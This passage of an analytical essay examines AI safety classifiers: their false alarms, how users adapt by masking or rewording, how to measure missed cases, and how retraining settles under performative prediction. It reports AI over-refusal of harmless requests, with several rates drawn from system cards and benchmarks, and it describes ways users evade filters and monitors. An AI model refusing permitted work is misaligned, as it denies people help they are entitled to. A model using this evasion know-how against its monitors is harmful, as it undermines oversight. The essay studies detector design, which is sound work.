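The advice available to developers was mixed. In April, Vaughan recommended giving Codex more context by describing the project and its defensive purpose at the start. Other suggestions were to reword sensitive requests, switch to a smaller model or verify one's identity with OpenAI. The July post advised developers to replace some ordinary technical terms and keep security work in short, separate sessions, but added that they shouldn't have to "self-censor legitimate technical vocabulary". Using a separate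 session also leaves out context, because Codex can't draw on the earlier conversation. These posts show that some developers are being advised to say less, but not how many followed the advice or whether their code suffered.

Verification doesn't always spare people this choice. In one report listed in the July post, false alarms had also blocked a user's verification, and other users complained of waiting for weeks.

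OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for Codex. When it introduced the safeguards, it said it expected them to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but a few dozen complaints aren't enough to check this without a count of all harmless sessions. Some flagged requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. The remaining sessions include correct detections as well as false alarms.

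Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many regular users. If 1% of harmless sessions triggered a false alarm, about 63% of developers would see at least one in 100 sessions, or a smaller share if the alarms clustered. A single false alarm may change how someone writes.

### How often leading models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request *over-refusal*. Early tests, such as XSTest, used harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used XSTest to study why a single word can matter so much. They trained small open models on example responses to harmful requests. After training on examples that began with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. It answered 71% when the examples gave only the reason.

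On one set of harmful requests, the model complied 2% of the time after either kind of training. On another, compliance rose from 2% to 6% when the training left out the apologies. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial wording. Companies train their leading models differently and on far more data, so these percentages don't apply to those models, but stock refusals may have the same effect on them.

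More recent figures come mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for harmless requests about advanced biology:

| Model | Harmless biology requests refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% |

These figures cover only the model's own refusals. Separate monitors can still block an answer the model was willing to give. In the same release, OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards, which it says block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before and can cause friction for harmless users. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases, but OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for it. A developer could therefore meet more false alarms even though the model itself became less likely to refuse.

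The same gap affects the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgemental caveats than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, but the company also ran these tests without the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk. A user flagged by mistake is therefore more likely to set off another false alarm.

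OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive security work, and it offers approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. That version still completed only 2.0% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version and 95.0% for a specialised model that requires separate approval. Removing the outer safeguards therefore helps an approved tester very little if the model itself still refuses. These figures aren't over-refusal rates for the public, because most people who send such requests should probably be refused.

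Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block what it calls a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that are close to dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When it redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, Anthropic said that harmless requests would trigger the classifier more often during routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

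An outside test suggests that these false alarms are unevenly distributed. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, so Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

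A student of chemistry or biology may similarly meet far more false alarms than the average user, although exam questions aren't ordinary conversations. Anthropic found very little over-refusal in Fable 5 on topics such as bias and users' wellbeing.

Sometimes the user has no context to leave out. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news story from June 2026, quotes a bug report describing a switch to a weaker model in a session where the user had typed only a greeting. Another user said Fable 5 wouldn't help edit a security architect's CV. That user could remove the job title, but would then get advice on a CV that no longer mentioned their profession.

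### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs show that some users leave after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied 15 models in two public collections of chats. The same model may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one another time, largely by chance, so comparing what users do next in each case gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. For about half of the models that could be measured precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to re-engage. The others showed no clear effect, though for one of them the estimate was an increase in re-engagement, because persistent users tried the refused request again.

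*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in about 2.5% of the responses sampled from one of those collections and under 1% of those from the other. The models that produced the responses are now old, and the counts include appropriate refusals.

Other people reword their request after a refusal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes an undergraduate who was practising for an interview and asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job in student housing. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications, so the student asked how to answer such a question and got a useful outline. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book, learned that it couldn't see them, insulted it and left. Both refusals were about what ChatGPT could do, not about any suspicion of the students.

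A survey respondent quoted in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) got around a refusal because the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly". This is direct evidence that a false alarm can lead a user who sees himself as honest to evade a safeguard, but the respondent didn't say what he changed.

People may also limit themselves to simpler requests. *MonitrLLM* (2026) quotes a participant who became frustrated with poor answers and went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT did well. Another participant rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 even though about a tenth of the content was inaccurate, and the problem wasn't visible in the transcript. This suggests that a company couldn't rely on ratings or logs to notice when answers got worse because users left something out.

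In the closest observed case of honest omission, a user deliberately withheld relevant facts to avoid a biased answer rather than a refusal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied people who thought ChatGPT agreed with them too readily. One had started to ask open questions without "any hint of preferred response or individual context". The user explained that when people mentioned feeling unwell after eating a banana, the chatbot was far too likely to blame the banana.

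### Explanations and the frequency of refusals

If honest users withhold context because refusals annoy them, a good explanation might help. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect satisfaction. They showed 599 participants a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Depending on the group, the system refused never, occasionally or often, and either explained its refusals or didn't. Some of its answers were true and others were invented.

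Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Even participants who received rare, explained refusals were slightly less satisfied on average than those who received no refusals. Participants liked true answers best, then invented answers, then refusals, although they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. Refusing some questions didn't make the system's other answers seem more reliable.

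When the system in this experiment refused, it said that it lacked information or had found conflicting information. These refusals were unrelated to safety and cast no suspicion on the user. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction, not what people left out afterwards. Still, if many people prefer an answer they think is inaccurate to no answer, they may accept a less complete answer to avoid a refusal.

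Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also rated explained refusals better than blunt ones but still well below full answers. How the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgements of what it ought to do, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04%. Users may therefore mind a false alarm less when it is explained but still have reason to avoid another.

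Research on online forums gives some reason to doubt that automated false alarms make people censor themselves. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) compared how people behaved after different kinds of moderators removed their posts. They censored themselves least after a removal by a bot and most after one by a team of human moderators. The researchers suggest that people see a bot as applying impersonal rules rather than judging them. A chatbot may feel less impersonal than a forum bot, especially if it refuses in the middle of a personal conversation, but nobody has compared the two.

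### Testing whether false alarms make people withhold context

There is strong evidence that false alarms happen and that people dislike refusals. It also shows that some users leave, switch to another service or reword their requests to avoid refusals. Honest users may then also withhold useful facts and get worse answers, because an assistant can't use a fact it doesn't have. This is a plausible inference from the rewording, but none of these studies observed the whole sequence.

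An experiment could test it directly. Researchers would give each participant two realistic tasks, such as getting advice for a small shop that has had a theft, along with a page of facts. One fact in each task would sound suspicious but change the correct advice. Participants would write their own messages, and the researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups for the first task:

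- The first group gets an ordinary answer.
- The second gets a false alarm after mentioning the suspicious-sounding fact.
- The third gets a technical error that has nothing to do with the message.

Everyone would then do the second task, and the researchers would count how many people mentioned its key fact. The third group would show whether people write less just because the first attempt failed. If 80% of people normally mention the fact but only 70% do after a false alarm, about 300 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

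To measure the effect on answer quality, the researchers would send each message that lacked the key fact to the same model twice, once as written and once with the fact restored. Experts would compare the two answers without knowing which was which. The model should have no safety switch during this part, so that a second false alarm doesn't hide how much the missing fact affects the answer.

The facts in such an experiment would be fictional, and people may be more reluctant to give up an answer about their own shop or health. To check how real users behave, a company could use its logs to compare harmless users whose messages scored just above the threshold with those whose messages scored just below it. The two groups should be similar apart from the false alarm. If the group just above the threshold wrote less detailed questions than the other group over the next few weeks, the alarm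 would be the likely reason.

The company would also need to ask some of them why. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) warns that transcripts often don't reveal what a user was thinking, since someone may end a chat because they are satisfied or have given up.

### Whether leaving out context does any harm

A sceptic could reply that people already tell chatbots too much, and that a false alarm that makes someone more reserved benefits them, because companies store chats and may later share or sell them. Leaving out details may not make the answers worse either. A chatbot doesn't need to know a developer's employer or a patient's name, and the user who stopped mentioning his own circumstances may have been right that the answers became less biased.

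Leaving out some details is clearly harmless or useful, but a false alarm is a poor guide to which ones. It draws the user's attention to whatever sounds dangerous, which may not identify anyone. The shop owner could protect his customers' privacy by omitting their names and the shop's address, and his first message may have contained neither. But he left out the theft, which identified nobody and determined what he should do first. A user who worries about privacy can usually keep the important fact and drop the identifying details, as long as the AI still answers when she includes that fact.

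False alarms can also make users start to worry about privacy. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, one user was advised to see a doctor after making remarks about alcohol and ageing, and no longer felt sure what the system would do with the information.

Users can supply missing facts after a poor first answer, but only if they realise that something is missing, which the shop owner had no reason to suspect. Adding facts gradually can also make answers less reliable. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models performed poorly when users spread their instructions over several messages, and recommends opening a new chat and stating everything at once. Fear of another false alarm also gives users a reason to open a new chat, but it discourages them from including all the context.

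## How adaptation changes a detector's error rates

A detector's error rates can change because users change what they write, even if the company doesn't modify the detector. An honest user who leaves a suspicious-sounding fact out of his next message may avoid a false alarm, while a user who hides his distress may cause the detector to miss a real case. Error rates therefore depend on who is using the detector and how they write at the time, so a rate measured at launch may be badly wrong a few months later.

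### One detector before and after users adapt

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, each with a different user, and 1,000 of them involve acute distress. At launch, the detector misses 10% of these 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000.

Over the following months, users learn what triggers the crisis response. Of the 1,000 distressed users, 300 now mask their distress, and the detector catches only 20% of them. It still catches 90% of the 700 who write as before. Half of the people it used to flag wrongly have learned to avoid whatever triggered it.

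| | At launch | After users adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 690 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 310 |
| False alarms | 990 | 495 |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 31% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 48% | 58% |
| False-negative rate on the launch test set | 10% | 10% |

Staff who review only flagged conversations see an improvement, because they have 1,185 flags to read instead of 1,890 and a larger share of them are real. They don't see the missed cases, which have tripled to 310. If the company repeats its original test, it will get a 10% miss rate again, because the test messages date from before users had a reason to mask. It might also take the higher precision as a reason to raise the threshold, which would increase the number of missed cases.

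The detector treats each kind of user exactly as it did at launch. It misses 10% of distressed people who write plainly and 80% of those who mask, and only the mix has changed. If *m* is the share of distressed users who mask, then

false-negative rate = 0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.8*m*.

The detector misses 17% of distressed users if a tenth of them mask their distress, and 45% if half do. These figures are hypothetical, because the evidence that people mask distress comes mostly from therapy and research studies rather than chatbots.

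The fall in false alarms isn't purely a gain either. Some of the 495 users who now avoid a false alarm get worse answers because they leave out context. The table doesn't record this.

### How feigning changes the figures

Feigning adds false alarms. Suppose that at launch 500 of the 99,000 users who aren't in distress pretend to be, and the detector flags 90% of them. They cause 450 false alarms, and the other 98,500 users cause 985. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, and precision falls from 48% to 39%. The detector still misses 100 people, so users in real distress are no worse off unless the company raises the threshold to get rid of the extra flags.

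This assumes that reviewers can recognise feigned distress. If they believed all 450 feigners, they would count 1,350 flags as correct and calculate precision as 58%, the same as in the masking example, though for a different reason.

Feigning and masking can also offset each other in the total number of flags. In the table, masking and avoidance removed 705 flags a month. About 780 feigners would add roughly as many, bringing the company's monthly total back to about 1,890.

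### What shifts when users adapt

The error rates depend on different parts of the detector's input. The false-negative rate depends only on what people in the state write, so masking raises it. The false-positive rate depends only on what everyone else writes, so feigning raises it and honest avoidance lowers it. Precision depends on both rates and on how common the state is. If π is the share of conversations with the state, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

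precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR].

Any of these changes is a distribution shift. New slang or a stressful exam season can also cause one, regardless of what the detector does. But when users adapt, they are reacting to the detector's behaviour, so improving it on last year's messages may not help for long.

### Labels gathered only where the detector fired

A company that reviews only flagged conversations can calculate its detector's precision but not its false-negative rate. In the example, reviewers would find 690 real cases whether the detector had missed 31 others or 3,100. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because a decision determines which cases anyone learns the truth about. A bank, for instance, finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends them the money. If the company trains its next detector on the labels from these reviews,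 the training data will include none of the real cases that the current detector missed.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked for cases that a detector had missed in real conversations. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, whose chatbot Ash offers mental health support. A separate classifier scans what Ash's users write and displays crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. The researchers had a language model read 20,000 random sessions four times each, all from users who had agreed to research use. The model marked 800 sessions as possibly involving such a risk.

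The classifier caught 456 of the 800. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash had offered crisis resources in its own reply. In the other three, which all concerned self-harm rather than suicide, the user received no crisis resources.

The safety system as a whole did much better than the classifier alone. Among the sessions the language model marked, the classifier missed 80 real cases and caught at most 456, a false-negative rate of at least about 15%. Nobody checked whether the 456 were real cases, and the rate would be higher if some were false alarms. For the whole system, Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800 sessions. But the 800 include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. Without those, the rate is about 0.56%.

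No psychologist read the other 19,200 sessions, so Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. If one in 200 of those sessions contained a risk that both the classifier and the language model missed, there would be 96 more missed cases, which is more than the 80 they found.

The rule for choosing sessions may also have affected the result. The psychologists found all three failures in the September 2025 half of the sample, where they saw sessions that the language model had marked at least once in four readings. They found none in the December half, where they saw only sessions it had marked at least three times. Ash may have improved, or the stricter rule may have left out sessions with failures.

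### Why rare states make this worse

In the example, one conversation in 100 involves acute distress. OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent was far lower, at 0.15% of weekly users. The company warned in October 2025 that this figure might change significantly as its definitions and methods improved and its users' behaviour changed.

With 150 cases per 100,000 conversations and the same adaptation, missed cases would rise from 15 to about 47, and precision from 12% to 17%. About one in 2,100 unflagged conversations would be a missed case. Someone who read 2,000 of them at random would have a 39% chance of finding no missed cases, and might conclude that the detector was working well.

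Small changes in a detector's error rates affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure still holds, the detector misses another 13,500 people a week for each percentage point added to its false-negative rate.

Precision on a test set is a very poor guide to precision in use, because test sets contain far more dangerous cases than real traffic. A test with one crisis in 700 conversations would be very inefficient. In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, 28.3% of them are emergencies, and OpenAI warns that the mix of topics doesn't match real use. A detector that misses 10% of emergencies and wrongly flags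 1% of other conversations would have a precision of 97% on this set, but 12% if 0.15% of conversations were emergencies.

A broad test can have the opposite problem and include too few crises. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined the 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations. Only 4.5%, or about 15, involved a suicidal crisis, while 26.8% concerned postpartum depression. With 15 cases, each miss adds almost seven percentage points to the false-negative rate.

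### What current systems score on fixed tests

The most recent tests use real messages, invented conversations or counselling transcripts, and they label different things.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., JMIR Mental Health, 2026) uses 2,252 messages selected from more than 239,000 in 12 public datasets. The labels are six kinds of crisis, including suicidal ideation, self-harm and violent thoughts, plus "no crisis". Four experts and three language models labelled the same 206 messages. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts most closely, so it labelled the other 2,046 alone. Five models then responded to those messages, and another language model rated the responses from harmful to fully appropriate.

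GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful responses, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. The study can't give a reliable false-negative rate for the main test set, though, because GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. If it missed a crisis, the test set has that message under "no crisis" or in the wrong category.

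In October 2026, Nix reported in TIME that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, 2026). The article was based on research from the data company Scale AI. In that study, *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's side. Three language models checked each final reply against a list of criteria for that conversation. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, weighted by importance. The best model met 93.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%.

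These scores are based on what a reply says, and a chatbot might recognise a crisis without mentioning it. Clinicians agreed less on recognition than on any of the six other qualities tested, partly because they differed on whether a reply had to name the distress. Every simulated user was in crisis, so the test can't produce a false-positive rate.

The much-quoted figure of 35% from this research is the share of recognised crises in which the chatbot's reply missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these cases and found that in 94.5% of them the chatbot offered some route to human help during the conversation, so only about 2% of recognised crises got none. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* wrongly describes the 35% as the share of test conversations in which chatbots recognised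 distress but offered no useful resources.

An error rate can depend heavily on who is writing. One model in the study returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. It returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The overall rate would therefore change with the mix of users even if nobody adapted.

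The lowest scores come from *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which audited three moderation systems on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's moderation service caught 9% of the cases that the researchers had labelled as harmful, Google's ShieldGemma caught 3% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 34%.

These figures show how well the systems detected harmful or inappropriate replies by therapists, not how well they detected people in distress. Kim and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases not flagged. Llama Guard's was 51%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 32% of the harmless cases, nearly the same share as it caught of the harmful ones. About 90% of its flags were for giving specialised advice, which therapists do routinely.

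The definition of the state can change an error rate as much as the detector can. Anthropic designed its classifier for suicide and self-harm to flag fictional scenarios as well as real risk. Flagging a novelist's fictional scene is correct under that definition, but it would be a false alarm if the label meant real distress. If novelists accounted for 300 of the 990 false alarms at launch in the example, the wider definition would raise precision from 48% to 63% with no change in what the detector flags.

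### Why these tests don't measure adapted users

The user messages in these tests don't change in response to the detector. In DistressBench, nearly all the longer conversations have exactly three user messages, and the user sends the same second message whether the first reply was kind or just a hotline number. Scale AI keeps half of the conversations private to detect models trained on the test, but this can't reveal a change in how real users write.

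The people whose words make up the texts also had little reason to avoid these detectors. The clients in Kim and colleagues' transcripts were talking to human counsellors. Kim and colleagues think coded language is a minor problem because people in therapy are usually straightforward, but that assumption is doubtful given how many therapy clients admit to hiding suicidal thoughts. Grin Lord, the head of Mpathic, which sells safety testing to AI developers, told GeekWire that most people at risk show it through subtle behaviour over time and don't say so directly.

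When labels are based on text, a test can also count a missed masked case as correct. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues define suicidal ideation as *expressing* thoughts of wanting to die. If someone has such thoughts but asks only for help sleeping, the correct label under this definition is "no crisis", and the test scores a detector as correct for not flagging the message. *CRADLE Bench*, a set of 600 clinician-labelled examples of crises and safety risks, has better labels than a test that relies on one model, but clinicians can't label what the writer left out either.

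Tests of indirect language come closer. Transluce, a nonprofit, simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of various models. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that models now handle obvious crises much better, but often treat a request for fiction about the user's own death as an ordinary writing task. Users who mask a crisis could exploit this weakness, but the result doesn't show how many would, or whether they would do so more often after an unwelcome crisis response.

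Fixed tests can also make a detector look worse than it is in normal use. OpenAI built some of its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests are still useful for comparing two models on the same hard cases. On one set of self-harm conversations, for example, OpenAI's automated graders rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies as compliant with the company's rules, up from 77% for the previous version. But a gain on old messages doesn't show how well the new model detects people who have adapted to it.

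### Reviewing unflagged conversations at random

The most direct way to find missed cases is to read some of the conversations that the detector didn't flag. After adaptation, the example has 98,815 unflagged conversations, 310 of them with distress. If reviewers read a random 5,000, they would expect to find about 16 of these. Each conversation in the sample represents about 20, so they would estimate roughly 310 missed cases. Allowing for sampling error, they would estimate a false-negative rate between about 19% and 40%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the old 10% was wrong.

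Reviewers can save time by reading more of the conversations that seem likely to contain a missed case, as long as they correct for it. If πᵢ is the probability that they review conversation *i*, the estimate is

missed cases = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the missed cases they find.

Suppose 5,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold. They include the 70 in which distressed people wrote plainly, while the 240 masked cases scored lower. Reviewers read one in five of those 5,000 and one in 50 of the other unflagged conversations, 2,876 in all. They would expect to find 14 plain cases, each counted as five, and about five masked cases, each counted as 50. The estimated total is still about 310, but finding one masked case more or fewer would change it by 50, so the estimate is least precise for the people who adapted.

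A language model can do the first reading, as in the Ash study, but people should also check a random sample of the conversations it does not flag. If the psychologists had read 1,000 of the other 19,200 Ash sessions and found no overlooked risks, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the 19,200, or 58 sessions, contained one.

For a 2025 study, Anthropic used Claude to label a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations, after requiring more than 80% agreement between Claude and human labellers. That level of agreement is far too low for detecting a rare state. A labeller that wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary conversations would find about 1,000 false cases per 100,000 conversations, compared with 150 real ones.

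The biggest weakness of random review is that reviewers see the same text as the detector, so they can miss masking too. If they recognised only half of the 240 masked cases, they would estimate the false-negative rate at 22% instead of 31%. Random review also lets strangers read private conversations that nothing had flagged as dangerous. If the company asks for consent, as Slingshot AI did, the people who agree may be less inclined to mask than those who refuse.

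### Comparing before and after a rule change

When a company introduces a new alert or lowers an alert's threshold, it can compare what users write before and after. To separate a change in the users from a change in the detector, it should keep a copy of the old detector and run it silently on the new messages. If the old detector's scores fall just after the change, the users or their messages are different.

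The comparison can't show why correct flags fell. In the example, they fell from 900 to 690 because people masked, but they would have fallen just as far if nobody had masked and the number of people in distress had dropped from 1,000 to 767. Introducing the rule in some regions first helps to exclude seasonal changes and news events as causes, but users in the other regions may hear about the rule and adapt early. A staggered introduction also can't show whether distressed people in the first regions are masking or have moved to another chatbot.

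In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its models' replies on suicide and self-harm in recent traffic fell short of its rules 65% less often than those of the 15 August version of GPT-5. Between the two versions, users discovered the safety routing and began discussing how it worked, so some of the improvement could reflect a different mix of conversations. But results also improved on OpenAI's tests with fixed conversations, so the better model probably explains much of it.

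### Tracking rewrites after a flag

A company can also look at what a user writes after triggering a behaviour switch. Reviewers would compare the flagged message with the next few and record whether the user repeated the request, explained it, removed the part that sounded dangerous, or left the conversation. Unlike a monthly total, this shows the adaptation as it happens.

Someone may reword a flagged message to correct the detector's mistake or to hide a real danger, and the rewrite can look the same. If 30% of the people flagged at launch reworded their messages, the rewrites would come from 270 people in distress and 297 who were not. A company that treated every rewrite as evasion would be wrong more than half the time. People also reword messages after ordinary replies, so the company needs a comparison group, such as users whose messages scored just below the threshold.

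This method misses the users who have adapted most completely. Someone who learned from a forum what to leave out may never trigger a flag, so the company has no rewrite to track. The company also can't follow a user who opens a new account or goes to a competitor.

### Simulating users who adapt

Researchers know a simulated user's true state because they choose it. They could have a language model play a user with a hidden state, a reason to dislike the behaviour switch and a memory of earlier chats, and then let it talk to the chatbot repeatedly. If the detector missed 10% of distressed users in the first round and 40% in the fifth, it would be vulnerable to adaptation even though it had passed an ordinary test. The simulation should also include users who were never in distress, to see whether they learn to avoid false alarms or start leaving out useful facts.

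DistressBench includes 20 conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each, in which trained human testers tried to provoke failures from one Google model, responding to what it said as they went. They succeeded in 18. But they were trying to make the model behave badly, whereas a person masking distress usually wants an ordinary conversation.

A simulated user adapts only as its designers and the underlying model allow. It may mask more skilfully than a frightened person, or less skilfully than someone with years of practice. New test accounts also lack a history, which matters when a system uses earlier chats. Common Sense Media reports that parents of its simulated teenagers received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI objected that much of the testing might have finished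 before the parental controls were fully active, but Common Sense Media disputes this for some accounts.

Even a realistic simulation can estimate only how often the detector misses people who mask (80% in the example), not *m*, the share of distressed users who mask. To estimate *m* roughly, researchers would need an anonymous survey like Knorr and Ammerman's.

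## What happens when the detector is retrained on adapted users

When a detector starts to miss more cases, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on recent conversations. But people wrote those conversations while adapting to the current detector, so retraining becomes part of a loop:

1. The company deploys a detector.
2. Users learn what triggers it and change what they write.
3. The company collects the changed conversations and labels them.
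4. It trains a new detector on them and deploys it.
5. Users adapt to the new detector, and the company collects data again.

AI companies rarely say how often they retrain their chatbots' detectors. *LiSA* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, reports that such safeguards usually stay largely fixed once they are in use. It studies settings where failures are rare, feedback comes as occasional user reports, and repeated retraining is often impractical.

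Not retraining a detector causes problems too. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop mathematically. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the data. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Its best-response model starts from what users want and how hard it is for them to change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains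 that performative prediction only assumes that users' reactions change smoothly.

Let θ stand for the detector's settings and D(θ) for the conversations that users produce while that detector is running. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is a penalty for the detector's errors on a conversation Z. Each retraining then chooses

θₜ₊₁ = arg min E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The new detector is the one that would have made the smallest errors on the data its predecessor produced. A detector is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produced gives the same detector.

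Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

- ε limits how far the conversations shift when the detector changes by one unit.
- γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When γ is high, the data clearly favour one detector over similar ones.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. When β is high, a small shift in the conversations can move the best detector a long way.

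Retraining therefore converges if users react weakly enough relative to the shape of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the best answer is 1 whenever the current model's answer is below ½, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A chat detector could go through a similar cycle. Suppose it flags a phrase and the users who mean harm stop using it. Only harmless users would then use the phrase in the next training set, so the next detector would allow it, and the users who mean harm could start using it again.

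Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank with data on 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten recorded features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but not when they were easy to change. A version that adjusted the model gradually also settled for small values of ε. None of the values tested met the theoretical condition that guarantees this, so retraining can settle even without the guarantee.

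The theory assumes that the same detector always produces the same data. That is doubtful for chatbots, because users remember earlier versions and share advice. In Shao and colleagues' model, for example, people respond to an average of past classifiers. The theory also describes a detector by its internal settings, which users never see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of the model's predictions, which are closer to what users react to.

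*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies these ideas to a chatbot safeguard. Zhu and Han repeatedly retrained a simple filter on simulated harmful prompts that changed in response to it, and both the filter and the prompts stabilised. Their proof also requires that the prompts react only weakly to changes in the filter. The simulation is poor evidence about evasion, though, because their formula for the attackers' response moves harmful prompts further into the region that the filter blocks, while real attackers would move them away from it.

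### A stable detector can be a bad one

A stable detector is the best one for the data it produces, but another detector might do better on the different data it would produce. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stability to an echo chamber, because the data a company then collects never contradict its model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable detector is close to the best possible one when users react weakly and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable detector can be far from the best without such conditions.

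The earlier threshold example shows how this can happen. Users in that example find it worthwhile to lower their risk scores by up to 0.2, so the company needs a threshold of 0.4 to refuse everyone whose true score is above 0.6.

If the company starts with a threshold of 0.6, retraining may never lower it to 0.4. Suppose scores come in hundredths, with equal numbers of users at each, and reviewers label every message correctly. The company changes the threshold only if the move would have reduced mistakes on the latest data.

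The first batch contains a cluster of messages at exactly 0.60, nearly all from people the company wants to stop, so the company lowers the threshold to 0.59. Users then rewrite their messages to score 0.59 if they still can, and the company lowers the threshold again. With each round, more harmless users have to rewrite too and join the cluster. When the threshold reaches 0.50, the cluster contains slightly more harmless users than harmful ones. Lowering the threshold further would increase mistakes on these data, so the company stops. Harmful users with true scores from 0.61 to 0.70 still get through.

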